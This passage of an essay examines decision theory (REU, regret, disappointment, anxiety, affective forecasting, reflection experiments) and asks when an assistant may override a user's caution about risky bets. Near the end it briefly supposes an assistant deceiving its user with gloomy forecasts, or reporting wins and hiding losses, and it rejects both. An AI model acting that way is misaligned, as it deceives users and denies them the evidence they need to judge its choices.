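An older defence of expected utility is that someone who accepts every favourable bet will, over enough bets, almost certainly come out ahead of someone who refuses them. The calculation is right. A hundred independent coin flips that each win $150 or lose $100 have an average total gain of $2,500 and only about a 1.8 percent chance of an overall loss.

Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, answer a closely related argument, that people should match their beliefs to known chances because they will lose money in the long run if they don't. They accept the conclusion but reject the reasoning, because the loss is guaranteed only over infinitely many gambles and it is unclear why that should matter to somebody who faces one. The same objection applies to the coin flip. We can also use REU to evaluate a long run as a single gamble. With r(p)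 = p² and utility equal to dollars, a hundred flips are worth about $1,800. A person can therefore refuse one flip and accept a hundred without disputing the law of averages.

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew instead defends maximising expected utility on grounds of accuracy, and Buchak works through an example in her reply. It has two bets on a fair coin, one paying 100 units of utility on heads and the other paying 100 on tails. An expected utility maximiser values each bet at 50, while a cautious person with r(p) = p² values each at 25. However the coin lands, one bet pays 100 and the other pays 0. The squared errors add up to 5,000 for the expected utility maximiser and 6,250 for the cautious person, so the cautious person's valuations are certain to be further overall from what the bets actually pay.

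Buchak answers that an act's value ranks it against other acts as a way of pursuing one's ends, rather than forecasting its result. A cautious person cares more about errors over bad results than over good ones, so they would not simply add up the squared errors. She concedes that REU values can't serve as accurate estimates in the ordinary sense. That seems acceptable, since the cautious person in the example still knows that the coin is fair and what each bet pays.

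### Refusing free evidence

The most troubling objection to REU is that it can make it rational to turn down free information. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that an expected utility maximiser never does worse, in expectation, by looking at free evidence before choosing, and does strictly better if the evidence might change the choice. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain that no theory that allows the Allais pattern can give the same guarantee, at least for sophisticated choosers.

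The numbers above show why. Someone who prefers L4 and learns for free whether the ticket is among the first eleven will end up with the results of L3. Hearing the news is therefore worth 0.9901 and not hearing it is worth 1, so Bob would leave the envelope unopened even if both choices were free.

Buchak explains this by pointing out that true evidence can mislead. If the winning ticket is number 1, learning that it is among the first eleven makes Bob more confident of winning $5 million, so he switches and gets nothing. Evidence that could change a decision nearly always carries some risk of changing it for the worse. The possible benefits always outweigh this risk for an expected utility maximiser, but they may not for someone who gives extra weight to bad outcomes.

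Ahmed finds it very strange that Bob thinks the news is not worth acting on before he hears it, but will think it was worth acting on whichever answer he gets. Buchak replies that each judgement is right at the time Bob makes it, and that there is no neutral standpoint from which to say which is better. This does not answer Ahmed's worry, because Bob knows in advance that he will change his mind whatever he hears.

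Buchak also suggested, as a fallback, that refusing free evidence may sometimes be a good way to pursue one's goals but still a failure as an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that this position isn't open to her. They assume that gathering evidence is good inquiry when it promotes accurate beliefs, and then ask how a cautious person should pursue accuracy. If r applies to the pursuit of any goal, it should apply to this one. And if someone cared only about accuracy, their practical reasons should not conflict with their duties as an inquirer. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that once r applies to accuracy, avoiding evidence can be the better choice even for a pure inquirer.

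They leave open whether to give up this kind of risk aversion or to accept that avoiding evidence can be reasonable. Resolute choice again avoids the problem, since someone who will keep to L4 whatever they learn has no reason to avoid the evidence, though Campbell-Moore and Salow call this vindication somewhat trivial. An assistant that applied a cautious user's r afresh at every step might decline to check a free forecast or price before acting, which few users would want.

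### Valuing chances themselves

Stefánsson and Bradley also want to allow that cautious people can be rational, but they reject Buchak's claim that risk attitudes are a third kind of attitude, alongside belief and desire. They think a risk attitude is a desire for a certain distribution of chances.

They argue against Chance Neutrality, their name for the principle that how likely something was no longer matters once you know whether it happened. Two of their examples suggest that reasonable people can disagree with it. Ann climbs mountains partly because climbing is dangerous. She doesn't want to die, but a climb with no risk would be worth little to her. Bob (a different Bob) doesn't want the watch his father plans to give to his sibling, but he is outraged at having had no chance of getting it. When his father tosses a coin for the watch, Bob is satisfied.

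Chance Neutrality has a surprising consequence. Stefánsson and Bradley use a version of decision theory by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, in which a prospect is worth the average value of the ways it might turn out:

V(lottery) = Σ P(Wᵢ | lottery) × V(lottery and Wᵢ)

Each Wᵢ is a complete way for things to turn out, and P is how strongly the person believes in it. If their beliefs match the known chances, each P equals the chance that the lottery gives to Wᵢ. If Chance Neutrality also holds, meaning that chances don't matter once the result is known, then V(lottery and Wᵢ) equals V(Wᵢ). The lottery is then worth the average value of its results, weighted by their chances, which is the expected utility rule. Stefánsson and Bradley think that rationality requires beliefs to match known chances. But they deny that rationality requires the expected utility rule, partly because of Rabin's proof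 about small and large bets. They conclude that it can't require Chance Neutrality either.

*What is Risk Aversion?* applies the idea to caution about money. Someone may value every dollar equally but value a 50% chance of $100 at less than $50 because of how they feel about chances. Buchak would describe this person with a utility function and a risk function, r. The paper's reply is that the person plainly wants to hold the $50 rather than the gamble and acts to bring that about, which matches Buchak's own account of desires as attitudes we try to make the world fit.

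The two accounts also disagree about some cases. Suppose you know that one coin is fair and that another has either two heads or two tails, but not which. Many people would pay more for a bet on the fair coin, even though they think heads is equally likely on both. REU gives the two bets the same value. If you value chances in themselves, the bets differ, because the fair coin definitely gives you a half chance of winning, while the other gives you either no chance or certainty. You will prefer the fair coin if going from no chance to a half chance matters more to you than going from a half chance to certainty.

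A person can also value chances of money and chances of health differently, so a professional gambler who is neutral about money may be very careful with their body. That avoids Armendt's objection to using a single r for everything, but it means an assistant has more to learn, since it could infer little about a user's attitude to surgery from their betting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes a general risk that theories which expand what people may care about end up ruling out almost nothing. Stefánsson and Bradley reply that they have added only chances, because people do seem to care about them.

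Both accounts weigh against overriding a user's caution, so the choice between them matters less here than one might expect. If Buchak is right, an assistant that overrides this caution replaces a permissible choice of means. If Stefánsson and Bradley are right, it ignores one of the user's ends, which is hard to defend as serving those ends.

### Reference points and mistaken odds

Pessimistic weighting can be hard to distinguish from loss aversion in coin flips. If neither user's utility is curved, a user with a λ of 2.25 and no probability weighting accepts exactly the same 50-50 bets between a loss and a gain as a user with no loss aversion and an r(0.5) of about 0.31.

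The pessimistic user and the loss-averse user choose differently when the starting point moves. Suppose the user has $100 less than before and can choose between $100 for certain and an even chance of $250 or nothing. The possible final sums are the same as in the original offer. The pessimistic user values the gamble at about $77 and takes the $100, which amounts to refusing the flip again. The loss-averse user counts from the new position and sees only gains, so he or she values the gamble at $125 and takes it. REU does not support that reversal, because Buchak stipulates that her theory does not treat gains and losses differently.

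Armendt points to a common pattern that no single r can produce. Many people prefer a sure $490 to an even chance of $1,000, but would rather take an even chance of losing $1,000 than lose $490 for certain. If every dollar counts equally, the first choice requires an r(0.5) below 0.49 and the second requires one above 0.51. Armendt suggests that a person might reasonably care about their reference point, or where they started from, even though it is unreasonable to change one's choice because the same options are described differently. He may be right, but the claim that reference points can reasonably matter needs a separate argument.

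The defence of decision weights also does little to justify the user's refusal of the coin flip. The flip already had a positive value under cumulative prospect theory with the typical decision weights but without λ. Under REU, with r(0.5) set to 0.42 to match those weights and utility equal to dollars, it scores about +5, so the user should accept.

Neither account justifies choices based on mistaken odds. Stefánsson and Bradley describe someone who knows that one lottery has a 0.3 chance of a prize and another a 0.2 chance, but is more confident of winning the second. She picks the worse lottery, and they regard this as irrational whatever her attitude to risk. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley treats choosing the higher chance of the result you prefer as a basic condition of rationality, and REU maximisers meet it when their beliefs match the chances. If a user misjudges the odds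 of the coin, an assistant can tell them the true odds and ask again without taking a side in the dispute over expected utility.

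## Do regret, disappointment and anxiety justify caution?

Someone who fully accepts expected utility theory may still have a good reason to refuse the coin flip, because they could lose $100 and also spend the evening wishing they had said no. That regret is one of the results of taking the bet, and an assistant that counts only the money leaves it out.

Take a user whose utility equals dollars, and suppose that regret after a loss is as bad for them as losing another c dollars. The flip is then worth

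0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × (100 + c) = 25 − c/2

and refusing maximises expected utility once c is above $50. For regret alone to produce a λ of 2.25, c would have to be $125, so the regret would have to be worse than the loss itself.

### Regret

The decision theorist David Bell argued in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* (1982) that money may not be a sufficient description of an outcome. People sometimes learn that another option would have turned out better, and they may give up some money to avoid finding themselves in that position. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden published a similar theory the same year. In their version, getting x when the other option would have given y is worth

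m(x, y) = u(x) + R(u(x) − u(y))

R is negative when x is the worse result (regret) and positive when it is the better one (rejoicing). To choose between options A and B, the person averages these values over everything that might happen. As Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue explain, this leaves just two functions, u and a function Q of differences in utility. The person picks A if

Σ pᵢ Q(u(aᵢ) − u(bᵢ)) > 0, where Q(z) = z + R(z) − R(−z)

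This theory does not support refusing the coin flip. Refusing can lead to regret too, since the user misses out on $150 if the coin lands heads. Accepting is better if Q(150) is greater than Q(100), which is true as long as regret doesn't shrink when the user misses out on more. The user should therefore accept, however strongly they feel regret. The $50 threshold above depends on the assumption that only a lost bet causes regret. That could be true if nobody tosses the coin after a refusal, or if the user blames themselves more for bets they took than for bets they turned down.

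Regret also explains less about the Allais choices than one might expect. In the ticket version, anyone who avoids L3 because they would regret giving up a sure million and getting nothing has the same reason to avoid L1. Someone who takes L1 and draws ticket 1 also gets nothing, when L2 would have paid a million. The comparisons are the same in both pairs, so regret theory requires the same choice in both. Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, do get the usual Allais pattern from a regret model, but they assume that L1 and L2 never win on the same draw. They also need regret to grow faster than the amount missed.

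### Disappointment

Disappointment comes from comparing a result with what the person expected from the same option. Bell's *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1985) points out that someone may be much happier to win $10,000 as a lottery's top prize than to receive $10,000 as its lowest prize. In Bell's model, as Laciana and Weber describe it, disappointment is proportional to how far a result falls below the gamble's average payoff, and elation is proportional to how far it rises above it. Let d be the cost of each dollar of shortfall and e the benefit of each dollar of surplus. Shortfalls and surpluses are equal on average, so

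value = average payoff − (d − e) × average shortfall

The coin flip has an average payoff of $25, so a loss falls $125 short of it. A loss happens half the time, so the average shortfall is $62.50. The flip is worth 25 − 62.5 × (d − e), and the user should refuse if d exceeds e by more than 0.4.

Much weaker disappointment can explain some cautious choices. In a later chapter, also called *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (1988), Bell imagines someone who swaps an even chance of $2,000 or nothing for a sure $950. If disappointment is the only motive, d needs to exceed e by just 0.1.

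Unlike regret, disappointment affects the two Allais pairs differently. Someone who holds L3 expects to become a millionaire and would be badly shocked to get nothing, while someone who holds L1 never expected to win. With utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million, Bell's model gives the common pattern if d − e is between about 0.99 and 1.10. That range is narrow, and its values are more than twice what the coin flip requires.

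### Anxiety

Regret and disappointment come after the result, but anxiety comes before it. The economists Andrew Caplin and John Leahy built this into expected utility theory in *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (2001). They let people value the states of mind that a gamble puts them in, including those they experience while they wait. In a simple version, a gamble L is worth

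V(L) = a(L) + Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)

where a(L) is the value of the feelings that L causes before its result is known. It is negative for dread and positive for pleasant anticipation.

The user should refuse the coin flip if waiting for the result is as bad as losing $25. That threshold is half the one for regret, because the user suffers the anxiety whether they win or lose. The user has little time to worry about a coin tossed at once, but may worry for decades about a pension invested in shares. Caplin and Leahy also show that anticipatory feelings can make people's plans inconsistent. A user might choose a safe investment to avoid a month of worry, then wish they held the riskier one once the month is over.

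Anxious caution may not involve loss aversion. In a review of research on loss aversion, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) cite a finding that people with generalised anxiety disorder are more risk averse than others but not more loss averse. An assistant that removed the loss-aversion parameter, λ, from such a user's fitted model would leave most of this caution in place. If it also maximised the average payoff, it would remove the caution but could leave the user with more to worry about.

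### Can redescription excuse any choice?

A more general version of this approach doesn't depend on feelings. Pettigrew (2015), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, argues that the orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's REU allows. He assigns utilities to outcomes together with the acts that produced them, as his blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III* explains. Winning $150 on a coin flip can then have a different utility from receiving $150 for certain.

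For the cautious person with r(p) = p², Pettigrew's method multiplies the utility of an even gamble's better result by 0.5²/0.5, or 0.5, and the utility of its worse result by (1 − 0.5²)/0.5, or 1.5. The win then counts as 75 and the loss as −150. Their ordinary average is −37.5, the same as the flip's value under REU.

Redescription reproduces the cautious choice without identifying any feeling behind it, so it does not support reading the 1.5 as the extra pain of losing through one's own gamble. The zero of the scale is arbitrary, so we can put it at the point where the user has lost $100. Losing then counts as 0 whether it comes from the flip or for certain, and the user still refuses the flip by the same margin of 37.5.

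Without some limit, redescribing outcomes in this way could also justify any choice. If "$100 lost on this flip" can result from only one act, we can give it whatever utility puts that act where the person ranked it. Someone who preferred L1 on Mondays and L2 on Tuesdays would count as maximising expected utility, and an assistant could not use one choice to predict the next. Buchak calls this problem belief and desire proliferation. Pettigrew avoids it by requiring that a single risk function derive all the new utilities from the utilities of sure outcomes. A person's preferences then determine their probabilities uniquely, and their utilities up to the choice of scale.

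Broome proposed a different limit in *Weighing Goods* (1991), allowing us to treat two outcomes as different only if it is rational to prefer one to the other. His example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences are circular unless staying at home after turning down the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after turning down Rome. Broome's rule allows this distinction only if it is rational for Maurice to mind being a coward.

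The pain of regret passes Broome's test easily, since nobody needs a special reason to avoid feeling bad. Merely describing the bet differently does not pass. The hard case is a person who would feel no regret but still objects to getting nothing after passing up a sure million. Whether that objection passes depends on whether it is rational, and we can't determine that from the axioms of expected utility theory.

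Buchak replies that redescription confuses means with ends. People value outcomes and choose acts for the sake of them, and "nothing, as a result of choosing L3" mixes an outcome with an act. On her view, the cautious person need not think that nothing from L3 is any worse than nothing from L1, because they dislike the gamble as a whole. Pettigrew answers with a case from the philosopher Bernard Williams. It seems reasonable to prefer that a prisoner be killed by a firing squad rather than by you, so an act can affect the value of its result. He admits that Buchak could say this holds only in moral cases, but sees no good reason to treat money differently.

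Buchak's and Pettigrew's theories recommend the same choices, so an assistant does not need to decide between them. A person's actual feelings matter more to an assistant, because they can change while the odds and payoffs stay the same, and because people can mispredict them.

### Do losses hurt as much as people expect?

Kermer, Driver-Linn and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Loss Aversion Is an Affective Forecasting Error*. In their first study, 54 people either played or watched a card-guessing game. The players received $5 and ended either $4 up or $4 down. The others predicted how they would have felt if they had played. These forecasters expected a loss to change their mood more than an equal gain. The real losers were much less unhappy than forecasters predicted, and the winners were not significantly happier than the losers. Only 25 people played, though, so the study could easily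 have missed a moderate difference.

The second study used a favourable coin flip. To check that people would dislike the bet, the researchers first asked a separate group, in which 16 of 21 people were unwilling to risk losing $3 for an even chance of winning $5. They then gave 51 students $5 each and tossed a coin for the same stakes. Beforehand, the students predicted that losing $3 would affect their mood more than winning $5, both immediately and ten minutes later. The losers felt better than they had predicted at both times, while the winners felt about as happy as they had predicted.

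The last 27 students also predicted what they would be thinking about. Those who lost had mostly expected to dwell on their disappointment, but they actually thought mostly about the $2 they still had. This comparison includes only 12 students.

Kermer and colleagues acknowledge that the $5 they gave participants was an easy consolation for losers. They reply that people failed to foresee how readily they would take comfort in it. That is fair, but a tenant who has lost the rent money has no such consolation. The researchers also accept that large losses may hurt more than equal gains please. They expect people to overestimate the pain even then, because earlier studies found that people overestimated the pain of losing a job and of getting unwelcome pregnancy test results.

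Later evidence mostly supports Kermer's finding about forecasts. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022) reports that people are good at predicting whether something will feel pleasant or unpleasant but tend to overestimate how strongly they will feel it. Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge cite a 2014 study which found that people's happiness after winning or losing was unrelated to how loss averse their choices had been. Whether losses and gains feel equally strong is less clear. *Comparing Gains and Losses* (McGraw, Larsen and colleagues, 2010) found that losses felt stronger than gains when people compared the two on a common scale, but not when they rated each separately. This casts some doubt on the comparison between Kermer's winners and losers, but less on the gap between what losers predicted and what they felt.

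### What a mistaken forecast changes

Suppose a user refuses the $150/$100 flip because they expect $60 worth of regret if they lose, but would really feel only $20 worth. The flip is worth −$5 with the regret they expect and +$15 with the regret they would feel. Their refusal depends on a false belief about an outcome, much as another user's might depend on a false belief about the coin. The assistant can tell the user what people usually feel after a small loss, then ask whether they still want to refuse.

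If the user still refuses, they may doubt that the average applies to them, which could be reasonable, or the feeling may never have been their reason for refusing. Kermer and colleagues conclude that loss aversion may lead people to choices that maximise neither their wealth nor their happiness, but this is a criticism only of someone trying to maximise one of them. People can care about keeping what they have as they care about keeping a promise, without first working out how bad they would feel if they failed.

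A mistaken forecast can also cause a real feeling. Someone who wrongly expects a loss to be crushing will worry while they wait for the result, and if the worry is as bad as losing $30, they are right to refuse the bet for as long as they hold the mistaken belief. An assistant could relieve the worry by correcting the belief. If it accepted the bet for the user without doing so, the user would still worry.

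People don't reliably correct these forecasts on their own. Kermer and colleagues explain that much of the coping happens outside awareness. People also have to remember accurately how they felt last time in order to learn from it. They might learn from repeated losses of the same kind within a short period. An assistant could help by recording how its user expected to feel and later asking how they felt. Those records would be better evidence about that user than an average over students.

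### When the assistant makes the choice

Delegation can change how a loss feels. A user who would feel $60 worth of regret after losing their own bet should refuse it, since the expected gain of $25 minus $30 of expected regret leaves the flip worth −$5. If the assistant had placed the bet, the same user might feel only $30 worth of regret, and the flip would be worth $10. An assistant that copied the user's refusal would then serve them badly, even though it correctly predicted their choice. But the user may worry more when someone else is in control, and anxiety worth $15 would return the flip's value to −$5.

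Delegating a decision may not reduce regret, because people can also regret having delegated. Kermer and colleagues told the last 27 students in their second study that they could decline the bet. Their forecasts and feelings were very similar to those of the students who had no choice. This is only weak evidence that having a choice makes little difference, since the experimenter encouraged them to play and nobody declined. The result also may not apply to handing a decision to an assistant.

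Disappointment should change less than regret, because it depends on what the user expected and not on who chose. It would therefore help an assistant to know which feeling the user fears when refusing a bet, though this may be hard to find out. In *Reply—Putting a Premium on Regret*, Bell (1985) reports the economist Paul Anand's worry that measurements of regret may also pick up disappointment. One possible test is to ask whether the user would still refuse the bet if somebody were going to toss the coin and announce the result anyway. Fear of regret should then weigh less heavily against the bet, because the user could also regret refusing it. Fear of disappointment should not change, because someone who has refused the bet has no winnings to hope for.

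An assistant could also reduce these feelings by controlling what the user knows. People can't regret missing a win they never hear about, or worry about a bet they don't know is pending. They are also less disappointed if they expect less. In *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, Bell notes that a $5,000 bonus delights an employee who expected nothing and disappoints one who expected $10,000. An assistant that always gave gloomy forecasts could make most results a pleasant surprise. But it would be deceiving its user, who might rely on those forecasts to decide how much to save.

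A user can reasonably ask not to hear about bets they turned down, or to receive results only once a quarter, because they know the information exists and can ask for it at any time. The assistant has to keep to the schedule whatever the results are. If it reported wins at once and stayed silent about losses, a user who knew this would take silence as bad news, so silence could comfort only a user who didn't know. Hiding losses would also deprive the user of experience that might teach them that losing hurts less than they fear, and of evidence they need to judge whether the assistant is choosing well.

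## When people reflect, do they treat these attitudes as mistakes?

If an assistant suspects that a user's caution is a mistake, it can explain why and let the user choose again. If the user then gives up the caution without pressure, it was more plausibly a mistake. If the user understands the explanation and still refuses the coin flip, the refusal more plausibly reflects what they want.

Savage, who proposed the sure-thing principle, violated his own theory when he first met the Allais choices, then convinced himself that he had made an error (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020). But he had built that theory on the principle, so he had more reason than most people to change his mind in its favour.

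### Arguments for the other side

In 1974 Tversky and his fellow psychologist Paul Slovic gave 29 people a pair of Allais-type problems. People who violated the sure-thing principle then read Savage's argument for it, and people who respected it read Allais's argument for violating it. When everyone chose again, violating the principle was still the most common pattern.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, point out that the sample was small and the choices were hypothetical. They add that Humphrey and Kruse have since repeated the experiment to modern standards and confirmed the result. Humphrey and Kruse's 147 subjects chose for real money. At first, 60 of them violated the principle, and 32 of these switched to respecting it after reading Savage's argument. Half of the 32 had started with the reverse of the Allais pattern, which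 nobody defends. But of the 87 who had respected the principle at first, 31 switched to the Allais pattern after reading Allais's argument. The overall rate of violation stayed at about 41 percent.

If a choice was a mistake whenever someone abandons it after hearing an explanation, then many people were mistaken to violate the principle and many others to respect it. Perhaps many of them had no firm view and were persuaded by whichever argument they read. An assistant that explained only the case for expected utility would change many users' minds, and could wrongly take this as proof that they had been mistaken.

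### Rules that people choose for themselves

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) wanted subjects to confront their own principles rather than an experimenter's argument. They define violating an axiom as a mistake if the person would stop violating it after understanding what the axiom and their own choices imply.

The study's 110 subjects, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first saw six axioms as picture rules, with coloured circles standing for unspecified lotteries. For each rule, they decided whether to let it make a choice for them or to make that choice themselves. They then worked through 33 lottery problems chosen to provoke violations. When subjects broke a rule they had selected, the researchers showed them the rule and their choices side by side. They could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or leave everything alone. A decision from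 any stage could determine their pay.

About 85 percent of subjects selected each axiom as a rule they wanted to follow, and 83 percent selected independence, the axiom that the Allais choices violate. Of those who selected independence, 75 percent went on to break it. Across all six axioms, in 468 cases a subject's lottery choices conflicted with a rule they had selected. Subjects changed their choices to fit the rule in 47 percent of these conflicts, dropped the rule in 13 percent and left the conflict unresolved in 37 percent.

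These totals overstate the evidence against the Allais choices because they include simpler axioms such as transitivity. Subjects brought their choices into line with transitivity 66 percent of the time, but with independence only 34 percent of the time, and almost half of the conflicts with independence stayed unresolved.

Subjects may also have revised their choices because they thought the researchers wanted them to, which is known as an experimenter demand effect. As a check, Nielsen and Rehbeck included the opposite of each axiom. The opposite of independence tells someone who prefers A to B to pick B once both are mixed with the same third lottery, which is a senseless rule. Only 14 percent of the laboratory subjects selected it. The researchers then ran a shorter version online with 500 people, and 25 percent selected it there, compared with 75 percent for independence. Some people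 who selected each rule then broke it, and they resolved the conflict as follows (a few did something else):

| Rule and setting | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit the rule | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Its opposite, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% |
| Its opposite, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% |

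Online, people changed their own choices to follow the senseless rule exactly as often as they did to follow independence, so the revision rates there are very little evidence about independence in particular. The remaining difference is that far more people wanted to follow independence than the senseless rule before they saw what that would require of them.

The online subjects also took a test of cognitive reflection, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. Among those who scored below average, 36 percent changed their lotteries to fit independence and 17 percent dropped independence. Among those who scored above average, 27 percent changed their lotteries and 30 percent dropped independence. If careful thought led people to independence, we would expect the reverse. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that the revised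 choices are the more considered ones.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data and ran a new experiment with 451 people on one of the simpler axioms. They confirm that people say they want to follow the axioms, but find evidence that people regard violations as mistakes for only two of the six, which do not include independence. They suggest that people may not recognise a violation of a complicated axiom even when someone points it out.

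Herweg and colleagues changed the design and got nearly the opposite of the original result. They dropped the senseless rules, which may have made the real axioms look good by comparison, and called the axioms "choice assistants" instead of "decision rules". They also displayed the gambles so that subjects could see what they might regret, and let them revisit all their choices, including the consistent ones. In this experiment, the axiom closest to the Allais choices was branch independence, the principle that a result two gambles share should not affect the choice between them. Only 40 percent of the 237 subjects at the University of Bonn wanted an assistant that applied it, whereas 82 percent of Nielsen and Rehbeck's subjects had selected the version in the earlier experiment. Across four axioms, about a quarter of the behaviour consisted of violations that the researchers could clearly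 classify. They judged 70 percent of these intentional and 30 percent mistakes.

Their method has its own bias, toward finding intentional violations. Anyone who did not select an axiom, broke it and then changed nothing counts as an intentional violator, though some of these people may have clicked through without thinking. The researchers also picked gambles in which regret gives people a reason to break the rules. The share of "mistakes" evidently depends a good deal on how the experimenter presents the axioms.

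### Does reflection make people bolder?

A user could accept every axiom of expected utility theory and still be very cautious, so these experiments don't show whether reflection changes how much risk people take. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about their retirement income.

In one version, the student chooses at age 35 between a safe $100,000 a year and a risky plan. The risky plan has equal chances of leading to one of two further choices at age 50. After bad luck, the student chooses between $72,000 a year for certain and an even chance of $108,000 or $52,000. After good luck, the choice is between $150,000 for certain and an even chance of $225,000 or $108,000. The students faced choices like these in seven formats. One showed a gamble in two stages, and another showed the same gamble with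 the probabilities already multiplied out. Expected utility theory implies that the format should make no difference. When a student chose differently in two formats, the researchers put both choices on one screen, asked whether it made sense to choose the same way in both, and let the student revise them.

Of these students, 237 came back for a second session two to four weeks later. Over the two sessions, their inconsistencies between formats fell from 22.4 percent of the possible number to 8.4 percent, and their circular preferences fell from 38.1 percent to 5.3 percent. Their answers also became much less erratic. Benjamin and colleagues found no systematic change in how risk averse the students were, though the estimate is too noisy to rule out a modest shift. The students resolved most of their contradictions but showed no sign that they considered caution itself a mistake.

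Demand effects are a concern here too. About half the time, the researchers asked students to reconsider choices that were already consistent. Students changed these 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 46.0 percent for inconsistent choices, so they weren't changing their answers whenever someone asked. They may still have changed them to look consistent once they saw a contradiction on the screen.

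Better evidence against a demand effect comes from the one principle that the students did not come round to, which is that a person should make the same choice whether or not they can see what might have happened instead. Under this principle, a student who has had bad luck and must choose between $72,000 and the gamble should choose the same way whether or not the screen also shows, greyed out, the $150,000 they could have had. Some students chose differently, and the number of such inconsistencies did not fall over repeated rounds of reconsideration. Students who merely wanted to please the researchers would presumably have corrected these as well. Benjamin and colleagues connect the result to reference points, since someone who compares their position with what might have been is using the missed outcome as a reference point. At least some people seem to stand by that comparison after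 thinking about it.

### The same patterns without any risk

Another way to look for error is to ask what causes the behaviour. To test this, Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, removed the risk from lotteries but kept the arithmetic.

A lottery in the experiment is a set of boxes containing money, and the subject receives the contents of one box opened at random. Its "deterministic mirror" uses the same boxes but pays their average for certain, so the mirror of a 10 percent chance of $25 pays $2.50. A mirror involves no risk, so a person's attitude to risk can't affect what it is worth to them. Anyone who values this mirror at something other than $2.50 has made a mistake.

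Under cumulative prospect theory with the 1992 medians, a 10 percent chance of $25 is worth about $3.70, more than its average payoff of $2.50. A 90 percent chance of $25 is worth about $17, well below its average payoff of $22.50. Oprea found that people make similar errors with mirrors, which pay a lottery's average for certain, and these errors are often as large as the ones they make with lotteries. He also found apparent loss aversion when the payment was certain and positive, so nobody could lose money. A mirror of the $150/$100 coin flip would pay half of $150 minus half of $100, or $25 for certain, so fear of losing can't explain why someone would turn it down.

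The people who showed these patterns most strongly with mirrors also tended to show them most strongly with lotteries. Oprea concludes that much of the behaviour behind prospect theory comes from mistakes people make on complex problems, not from their preferences about risk. If so, an assistant that removed λ and the decision weights would mostly be correcting its user's arithmetic, which few users would mind.

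Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed Oprea's data and found that 75 percent of the subjects had made errors on the questions that checked whether they understood the instructions. The similarity between lotteries and mirrors came from these subjects, who also chose options that were worse in every respect five to ten times as often as people in earlier studies. The subjects who made no errors typically valued mirrors at the amount the mirrors paid out, and valued lotteries differently. Many people may have priced mirrors as if they were lotteries because they did not understand that the payment was certain.

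Oprea replied that the link between a person's mistakes with mirrors and their behaviour with lotteries is about as strong among subjects who made no errors in training. This is a good answer to the objection that confusion about the instructions explains everything, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the original one, that the same faulty shortcuts affect choices about lotteries to some extent. Other critics have argued that the original conclusion doesn't follow, because risk preferences may share features with the way people value other things and still be preferences. For example, a person might be cautious about any offer they find hard to evaluate, whether or not it involves chance.

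As of 2026, it looks doubtful that people treat lotteries and mirrors virtually alike, but some of their errors do appear to carry over from one to the other. Nobody has established how much of ordinary risk-taking those errors explain. The quarter of subjects who passed every check may not be typical of people choosing an insurance policy, because if most people misread a carefully explained experiment, they probably misread policies too.

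### Not being sure what a gamble is worth

A related explanation is that people can understand a gamble and still be unsure what it's worth to them. The economists Benjamin Enke and Thomas Graeber measured this doubt, which they call "cognitive uncertainty", by asking people how sure they were of their own valuations. People who were less sure responded less to differences in probability, which is the main feature of probability weighting. The idea is that an unsure person starts from a middling guess and adjusts it too little.

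This could account for the $14 and $78 at which Tversky and Kahneman's median student valued 5 and 95 percent chances of $100. Someone who put 71 percent of the weight on the true average payoff and 29 percent on a default guess of $36 would give both answers:

0.71 × 5 + 0.29 × 36 ≈ 14, and 0.71 × 95 + 0.29 × 36 ≈ 78

Two adjustable numbers can always be made to match two answers, so this only shows how the explanation works. But the explanation matters to an assistant. On this account, the person overpays for long shots because they can't work out the right price, not because they want to, and they would presumably be glad of help from something that can.

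A person who knows that the average payoff is $5 may still be unsure how much they would mind losing. An assistant can't remove that doubt by doing the calculation, and caution may be a sensible response to it.

### Weighting, losses and caution

The case for error is strongest for one part of probability weighting, the tendency to overpay for long shots. People who do this are probably responding too weakly to the odds, as both Oprea's results and the work on cognitive uncertainty suggest. The case is weaker for the extra weight that people give to certainty, which produces the Allais choices, because a substantial minority keep those choices, or adopt them, after reading the arguments. An assistant would therefore have more justification for talking a user out of a lottery ticket than for gambling with the user's guaranteed million.

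The reflection experiments offer almost no direct evidence about loss aversion. Prizes ranged from $0 to $30 in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment and from €0 to €60 in Herweg and colleagues', and the Cornell students chose among retirement incomes, so nobody had to decide whether to risk their own money.

Other work helps to separate a dislike of losing from a reaction to the word "loss". Harrison and Swarthout (2016), in *Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory*, gave 177 undergraduates and 94 business students 100 choices each, for real money. In some choices, subjects first received a sum of money, and the outcomes were described as losses from it. Most subjects ignored the description and judged the options by how much money they would end up with. Those who reacted to it were plausibly making an error that most subjects avoided. But no subject could leave with less money than they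 brought, and subjects were more sensitive to losses when they had earned the starting sum. We can therefore infer little from the experiment about a tenant who might lose the rent money.

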